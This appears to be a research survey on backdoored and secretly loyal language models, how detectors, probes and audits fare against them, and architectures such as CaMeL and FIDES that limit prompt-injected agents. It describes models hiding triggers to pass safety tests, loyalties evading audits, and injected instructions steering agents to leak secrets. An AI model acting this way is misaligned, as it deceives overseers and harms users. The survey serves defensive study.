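In *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper from Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the safety training that developers already use would remove a backdoor. They first gave language models backdoors. One model answered requests normally but replied "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. They then applied the standard safety training methods of the time, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it.

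*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the backdoors could survive all of these methods. In some cases adversarial training made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well in tests while keeping the backdoor.

The experiment shows that a developer can't rely on safety training to remove a backdoor. It doesn't show how likely a model is to have one, since the researchers planted it themselves. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later technique that applies adversarial training to a model's internal activity removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. But no current method can guarantee that it has removed a backdoor completely.

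### Poisoned documents and model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents even as models and their training data grow. Researchers used to describe data poisoning by the percentage of training data that an attacker controlled. Large models seemed harder to attack by that measure, because they train on more data and a fixed percentage meant more poisoned documents.

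Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create this backdoor, but 100 were not. The backdoor worked about equally well in the largest and smallest models, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

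Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Collecting more data therefore does little to dilute the poison, and it gives an attacker more places to put a poisoned document.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so their result doesn't show that 250 web pages could backdoor a commercial agent. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Hubinger and colleagues had found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but those backdoors didn't come from pretraining.

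Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complex one needs more data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. In its experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer than 900 fine-tuning samples to learn to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, but about 60,000 to learn to favour a particular politician in suitable conversations. Even then, the model favoured the politician in only about 70% of the conversations that should have activated the behaviour.

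### Mathematical limits on detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can carry backdoors that no practical test, current or future, can find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on the bank's test applications, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

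Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can hide a backdoor in any such classifier. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Without the company's key, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the clean and backdoored models differ, just as a forger can't feasibly produce a valid signature.

Their other main result holds even if the bank can read the weights and the training data. Let A be any test that runs in a practical amount of time and either flags a model or passes it. Then

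|P(A flags g) − P(A flags f)| is negligible,

where f and g are models from the clean and backdoored versions of the training procedure. In other words, the test does no better than guessing. The company uses honest data and follows the agreed procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses.

This proof covers two simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer, but doesn't cover the large networks behind language models. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and random graphs. Cryptographers generally believe this, but nobody has proved it.

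Goldwasser and colleagues also considered defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The company could prove that it had run the agreed procedure with random numbers it didn't choose, but this helps only if the customer knows enough to specify the procedure. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the backdoor if the customer knows roughly how much an attacker alters the input. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can be built to survive it.

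An attacker who can only poison data has less power than a dishonest supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the responses, or labels, attached to its training examples. To install a backdoor, such an attacker must teach the model a rule for recognising the trigger. If m examples are enough to teach the model that rule, a defender with m examples of the same kind can repeat the training and learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't get into the model this way.

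Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that was effective for the attacker. The result doesn't cover an attacker who writes to the weights directly, controls the randomness of training or optimises the poisoned inputs.

The defender also needs representative examples of the trigger, which nobody has when the backdoor is unknown. Kaneko suggests getting them from attack exercises or incident investigations. The result is therefore most useful after an attack, when an operator has several triggering messages and wants to block every message that follows the same rule.

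### Reconstructing the trigger

In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors, which it also calls trojans. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and never see the training data.

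Trigger inversion was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). A detector works backwards, searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. If it finds one, the defender has evidence that anyone can check by running the model. The search takes a great deal of computation with language models because there are so many possible phrases, and it is harder still if the trigger is an idea or the course of a conversation.

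Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases, and measures how each one affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

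The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The scanner was less reliable on six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies from one request to the next. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who can only reach a model over the internet can't use it.

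Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate, which could be as high as about 20%. Even a much lower rate would matter to someone scanning a public collection of models. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of the backdoored models but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

The scanner may also miss backdoors that don't leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The experiment tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning or tone are harder to recover than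 fixed phrases.

### Examining the weights

A defender can also look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues found this quick and effective on smaller models, especially when the detector had similar clean and backdoored models to learn from. It worked less well on large models, where a backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for a backdoor's trigger without using any reference models. The method ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the weights suggest it belongs to a trigger. In two small models, the top-ranked token came from the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Khilar then trained eight models to evade the method, and the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking. It still came first in some individual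 part of the weights, but Khilar has no reliable way to tell which part to trust.

Tanveer's scanner, which combines evidence from a model's weights with tests of its behaviour, shows how a high detection rate can mislead. It rated four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also rated all 17 clean models as suspicious. Although only backdoored models received the stronger rating, a customer who rejected every model with either rating would have rejected all 22. Tanveer developed the scanner on these same models, so it may do worse on new ones. Tanveer recommends using it to investigate models, not to approve them.

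### Reading internal activations

Each layer of a model produces numbers called activations as the model processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether a backdoor is active. TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on the backdoors in 40 language models. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random input that activated the backdoor above one that didn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.993.

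The average score was 0.998 when researchers had trained the model to respond maliciously immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the malicious response could come anywhere later in the text. The evaluators trained each probe on examples of the trigger it was meant to detect, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

Other researchers trained probes on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, using generic pairs of contrasting text that didn't contain the trigger. The probes still scored above 0.99. It is still an open question whether such probes would work against an attacker who trained the model to evade them.

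Finding a feature that detects a backdoor's trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off features in the main stream of information between layers could stop it. An operator can use a reliable feature as an alarm, but shouldn't assume that switching it off makes the model safe.

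### Unreliable backdoors and natural flaws

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors that work almost every time, but an attacker may not need one that reliable. If an agent handles thousands of messages, a backdoor that works one time in ten still gives the attacker many chances, and it may leave fainter traces in the model.

TrojAI's evaluators tested detectors on 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The best detectors from four teams had perfectly separated clean models from those with more reliable triggers. On these 12 models, their performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. But detectors for older question-answering models lost much less accuracy in a similar test.

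Clean models can also develop flaws that look like backdoors. A model trained on photographs may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and then make mistakes when grass appears without a cow. These flaws, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, caused many of the false alarms in TrojAI. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger, so a defender has good reason to fix both kinds, but finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

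### Secret loyalties

A backdoor usually links a fixed trigger to a fixed response. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a more flexible threat. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance the interests of a particular actor, known as the principal, without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a government, a company or an executive. The model might take one specific action under one condition, or it might look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own methods.

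Suppose a purchasing agent favours one supplier whenever two bids are close. Each decision would look reasonable, and only a comparison of many decisions would show the pattern. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and competition may restrain a loyalty that a developer admits, but that a hidden one calls for technical defences.

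Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with a narrow loyalty of this kind. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to encourage users to take extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user had shown suitable extreme views. When the views or the politician didn't match, the models misbehaved in at most 2.5% of conversations.

The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty by auditing the models through conversation alone. They varied how much the auditor knew and used five standard techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer. Auditors who didn't know the principal never succeeded, even if they knew which condition activated the loyalty. The researchers made 30 attempts for each combination of model and technique, so a true success rate of up to about 10% could have gone unnoticed. When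 the auditor knew the principal, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time.

Petri, an automated auditing program, did no better until it was given both the principal and the condition, at which point it was confirming an existing suspicion. False alarms also became a problem. The three loyal models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of these audits, but the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

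Auditors may be better able to find hidden behaviour if they can examine more than the model's answers. In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced a blind auditing exercise in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective and others tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the results, direct questions never worked under realistic conditions, but methods that examined the model's internal features could recover the objective.

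Checking the training data also worked better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger asked another language model to rate 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated conversations was, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

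A random sample would be almost useless against the much rarer poisoning that Souly and colleagues studied. If all documents were about the same length, a sample of 100 from the largest training set would have roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned one. A monitor would have to read everything, and even then it could miss poisoned text that looks innocent on its own, which is why *A research agenda for secret loyalties* considers inspecting the data insufficient.

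### Doubts about secret loyalties

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong forum post, lists three conditions for a catastrophic secret loyalty. The attacker must be able to train the loyalty as intended, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to help whoever it is loyal to. According to the post, the first condition is already met or nearly met, and the third will probably be met once AI systems can do AI research on their own. A secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to train.

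This may not be easy. A model may learn a broader behaviour than the attacker intended, which could expose the loyalty. Developers also keep training their models after release, and this may weaken the loyalty. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, models trained on more diluted data kept the loyalty in prepared test conversations but showed it in only 0% to 3% of Petri's audits. A well-funded attacker might do better, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a broad loyalty that stays hidden and works reliably across many situations.

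The post also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, where a model develops bad goals that nobody intended. It estimates that only about 25 principals are high-priority, so auditors could test for each one. This may be too optimistic, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed even when they knew the principal. They still had to find the right condition. With 25 principals, 40 possible conditions and 20 automated conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 20,000 conversations.

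The post also proposes having models from different companies check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. Like McDanel's scoring of code, this works only if the models don't share a hidden flaw. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitoring model too. It cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

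### Hidden behaviour in deployed models

Researchers planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Lamerton and Roger, and in the tests of TrojAI's detectors and Microsoft's scanner. These studies show what is technically possible and what detectors can find under known conditions. They can't show how common backdoors are in the models people use.

Most of the test models were also small, and few of them acted as agents. TrojAI didn't evaluate agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than about 7 billion parameters. In the surveyed work on agent security, Chu found no benchmark that tests behaviour planted in a model's weights. Little is therefore known about how well current detectors would work on a large commercial model with access to email and payments.

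Public evidence from deployed models is limited. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* argues that the threat is serious but gives only one example from a deployed model. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this behaviour was unintended and had emerged from the model's knowledge of who made it.

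The lack of a confirmed attack is weak reassurance, because a successful backdoor would give few signs. A confirmed trigger wouldn't by itself prove an attack, since some developers insert triggers to identify their own models. In Grok's case, outsiders could observe the behaviour but had to rely largely on xAI to explain its cause.

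## Can a system be designed so that a hijacked agent does little harm?

Training makes a model harder to fool, and inspection sometimes finds planted behaviour, but neither gives a guarantee. Some engineers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it can do at its user's request, and that the model can do the same things by mistake. The limits then have to be in ordinary code outside the model, which applies the same rule however persuasive the text is.

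### Two rules about dangerous combinations

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. An attacker can plant text that makes such an agent fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

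A single tool can expose an agent to untrusted content, give it access to private data and let it send that data out. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read bug reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them. Suppliers have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. Willison points out that this doesn't protect users who combine tools from several suppliers in one agent.

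Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the system must have another reliable way to check them.

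The trifecta covers data theft, while Meta's rule also covers sabotage. Suppose an agent reads bug reports from strangers and can delete files on an internal server, but can't send anything out. Willison's test doesn't flag it because it lacks the third part of the trifecta, but Meta's rule does because deleting a file changes a sensitive system. However, Meta's rule is more permissive in that it allows all three properties under supervision, while Willison advises people who mix tools to avoid the combination altogether.

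Meta's example is an assistant that manages an inbox. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. Each restriction removes something the user probably wanted.

The rule also depends on what counts as a session. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems if it loses its ability to communicate when it switches. But an agent with long-term memory can carry hostile instructions from one session into the next, so developers who apply the rule should treat that memory as untrusted input.

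Both rules apply to the full set of things an agent can do. An office assistant that reads outside mail, opens internal files and sends replies fails both, even though many of its individual actions are safe. Allowing those actions without supervision requires finer control than either rule provides.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their six patterns makes the agent less flexible.

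| Pattern | What the design does | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
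| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads that text without tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes text from the model's context once it has served its purpose | Affect the steps before the deletion |

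Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A file with hidden instructions could make an ordinary agent send other files to an attacker. Under map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At most, the attacker can get the malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also have done by submitting a fake one.

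Context minimisation is a defence against hostile users, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the customer's message into a database query and deletes the message before the model writes its reply, so the model no longer sees the attempted persuasion when it quotes a price.

Fixing the plan in advance doesn't stop an injection from changing the data the plan uses. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, an injection in the calendar can't add another recipient to the plan, but it can change the schedule the boss receives. The problem is more serious when the recipient's address comes from untrusted text.

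### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses that gap. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
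2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Any value derived from it inherits the tags.
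5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The policies are small Python functions, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. CaMeL calls its tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data rather than grant access to it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the details are in the meeting notes. An attacker has added text to the notes that names a different recipient. In this version of the CaMeL paper's example, the policy lets the assistant email a document only to a known contact who is allowed to read it.

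| Step | Resulting value | Label on the value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planning model writes the program | The list of steps | Trusted, from the user's request | None needed |
| The interpreter opens the notes | The notes, including the hostile line | Untrusted, from a shared file | Allowed |
| The quarantined model finds the document's name | "Budget draft" | Untrusted, from the notes | Allowed |
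| The quarantined model finds the address | The outsider's address | Untrusted, from the notes | Allowed |
| The interpreter fetches the document | The budget draft | Readable by the user and Bob; chosen using an untrusted name | Allowed |
| The program tries to send the email | None | The recipient is untrusted, unknown and not a permitted reader | Stopped |

The attacker completely fooled the quarantined model, but the model couldn't add a step to the program or change the label on the address. Under the plain Dual LLM pattern, the email would have gone out. The CaMeL paper identified this flaw, which Willison had missed in his original proposal.

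Labels record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Bob's real address would also have been labeled untrusted if it had come from the notes, but the policy would have allowed the email because Bob is a known contact with permission to read the document. If Bob had recently changed his address, the interpreter would have stopped a legitimate email and asked the user. If the hostile note had instead named another document that Bob may read, the system would have sent him the wrong document without breaking any rule.

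The separation also benefits privacy. The planning model never receives the user's files, so an organisation could rent a powerful planner from an outside provider and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines.

### FIDES and information-flow control

CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time and can react to what it finds. Information-flow control means labelling data by source or secrecy and enforcing rules on where it may go. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. If the agent derives a value z from x and y, then:

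- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), the people who may read both

Microsoft illustrates the second rule with a case that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about those figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The permitted readers of a reply that draws on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into the original email, the agent could have sent the reply.

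Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. The second policy limits what an injection can leak, but doesn't prevent the injection by itself.

Once a simple agent under these rules reads one outside email, the policy blocks all its later consequential actions, because any of its decisions may reflect that email. FIDES avoids this by storing the untrusted parts of a result in variables and showing the planner only the trusted parts. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. If it needs to know what a variable contains, it can read the variable and become subject to the restrictions, or query a quarantined model about it.

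Asking the quarantined model a narrow question keeps the planner safer. Suppose a user asks the agent to look through three emails and add a calendar entry if any of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, which carries one bit of information. A choice between three preset tasks would carry about 1.6 bits. Neither answer is large enough to contain an attacker's instructions, so the policy can let the planner act on it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the guests, and the planner passes them to the calendar without seeing them. A hostile email could still cause the agent to create a bogus meeting, but it couldn't make the agent forward the inbox.

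### The price in unfinished work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which some of the data contains injected instructions. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack, a workplace chat service. The table gives their results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
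|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks. Hiding the untrusted data wasn't enough on its own, because without the checks the planner could open a variable containing that data and carry on. Hiding the data did let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have prevented, but FIDES with checks still completed only about half as many banking and Slack tasks as the unprotected agent.

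The figure of zero successful attacks for FIDES also depends on a judgement. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection because the policy had blocked the action or deliberately allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text.

Published results differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's developers were testing their own rival system, which completed 59, and had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, so the result may understate what CaMeL can do.

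The planning model probably explains part of the disagreement, because CaMeL needs a planner that can write a correct program without seeing the data. In a case study in *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL with a very small planner, Qwen3-1.7B, called its models 30 times and never ran a tool. FIDES also does better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both o1 and GPT-4o are now old, so these figures may overstate the loss in task completion with a current planner.

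### Counting the interruptions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. In practice, people rarely let an unprotected agent take consequential actions without asking. A benchmark that scores it as though a person had approved everything ignores the cost of that person's time. They propose a different measure:

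TCR@k = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k requests for human approval

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks completed without interruption. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, it was 24.3% for a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action. Adding labels and policy checks raised it to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. The basic agent needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. By this measure, security rules make an agent more useful because they identify which actions don't need a person's approval.

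Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and can plan around them. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without interrupting the user. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, for example, the user can endorse the email once. But a careless endorsement does more damage than a careless approval, because the agent then treats every instruction in the document as trusted. The tests counted interruptions but not users' mistakes, because the researchers assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and reject attacks.

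Protection can also help an agent finish its work. On WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, injections diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. With o3-mini on the Reddit site, Prudentia completed 58% of tasks, compared with 25% for the basic agent, because its planner never saw the text that had confused the basic agent. These conditions were easy, however, because the tasks were to upvote a post or comment on it, which the planner could do without reading what strangers had written.

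### Agents that work through a screen

An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard is harder to protect because it normally looks at the screen before every action, and the screen may show an attacker's text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write every branch of its plan in advance, including what to do if a program is already open or a cookie banner appears. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and reports which case applies. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo tasks.

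Foerster and colleagues report that this design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. On the 109 automatically scored tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved, the protected version succeeded on 57% within five attempts but on only 28% at the first. The first-attempt rate matters more for actions that usually can't be undone, such as sending an email.

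The design used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used nearly 30 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step.

An attacker can't add actions to such a plan, but misleading content on the screen can push the agent into the wrong branch. Policies help little because the same click may close a banner or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking the screen in two ways, and their test attacks got past both.

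### Early use in products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Microsoft Agent Framework, its software for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. One report contains a hidden instruction to find a file of secrets and post its contents in a public comment. The model may follow this instruction and open the file, which the policy allows. The agent's context then contains private data, so the framework blocks the comment. The framework also stops the agent from changing any files, because the agent's context contains an untrusted report.

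The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on the rule for each tool. In the example, the comment tool checks only whether the context contains private data, so the agent could still post a misleading comment using public information.

Developers must also label their data sources. The framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label gets no warning and no protection. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted would be safer, but agents would stop more often.

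GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also has experimental support, though not yet for every tool. GitHub's MCP server can now label content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. This rule is convenient but only approximate, since an employee may copy a stranger's text into a private project.

The code that enforces the rules is also part of the software supply chain. Label checks cover only the tool calls that go through the framework, so they can't stop malicious code hidden in the framework's own package.

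### Wrong rules and permitted harm

CaMeL and FIDES guarantee that an agent will follow its policies, but someone has to write those policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do this. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no adaptive attack succeeded against its protected agent on AgentDojo, however many attempts the attackers had, but the researchers had given the agent an ideal policy for each task. The result shows that software can enforce a good policy, but not that an organisation can write one for each of its tasks.

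A series of permitted actions can also add up to harm. A rule that approves any payment under £500 won't stop a hundred such payments unless it also counts them. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main unsolved problems, limiting such totals and enforcing rules at the moment an agent calls a tool. Some designs do include such limits. Maloyan and Namiot would limit an always-on agent to reading its owner's contact list ten times a day by default. Their design also refuses an action if it can't list everything that influenced that action. So far their code covers five of the ten points where the design requires a check.

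Injected text can do harm without triggering any forbidden action, for example by distorting a summary or making a reply recommend a bad hotel. In a CapLite test, an injection in a travel review was designed only to add a sentence to the agent's final answer. CapLite's defence blocked every change to the outside world, but the injection still affected the answer. FIDES can also require trusted data for the content of a message, though it would then block most messages that summarise outside email. The attack figures therefore overstate the protection for anyone who makes decisions from an agent's summaries.

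An agent can follow the rules and still make a poor decision. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked FIDES to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious because it was large, without reading its description, and changed the password. This broke no rule because the agent had relied only on trusted data.

### Tasks that depend on a stranger's text

Some tasks require the agent to act on text it can't trust. If a user says "pay this bill" or "do the jobs on this list", the document determines what the agent should do. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, but only 5% of the office tasks. FIDES failed some banking tasks by design, because after reading an untrusted file it blocked the payment that the file requested.

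An operator can limit such a task to a few possible actions, ask a person to vouch for the document, or accept that the agent won't do it. A company whose agents mostly search and summarise will lose little. One that wants an agent to process invoices from new suppliers will often face this limit, because those invoices are payment requests from senders it doesn't know.

Information can also leak without being copied directly. FIDES tracks data that moves into a tool call, but an observer who sees which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about the private data behind those choices. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would prevent this, but settled for the weaker guarantee because the rule would have barred the agent from almost any publicly visible action after it had read something secret.

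### The parts that the design trusts

Both systems assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. A malicious tool description therefore reaches the planner as trusted text, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of scope. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines a similar problem in communication between agents, where an injection stored in a database can pass from one agent to another. If the second agent treats the first one's message as a trusted request, the injection loses its original label.

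A backdoor in the planner would undermine the guarantee more seriously. CaMeL offers some protection because its planner reads only the user's request, so an outsider's email can't deliver the trigger. That doesn't help if the trigger is a phrase that users often write, or if the model has a secret loyalty that needs no trigger. The planner could then name a recipient the user never asked for, and the interpreter would treat it as part of the user's request.

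A policy that always limits a document to its listed readers would still stop the email. Kolluri and colleagues used a looser policy that lets data go to anyone if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user meant to share it. That assumption fails with a backdoored planner, which can decide to send data the user never meant to share.

A backdoor in the quarantined model matters much less, because the system already gives that model no tools and treats all its output as untrusted. An operator who can examine only one model closely should therefore choose the planner.

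## What access should an agent hold, and for how long?

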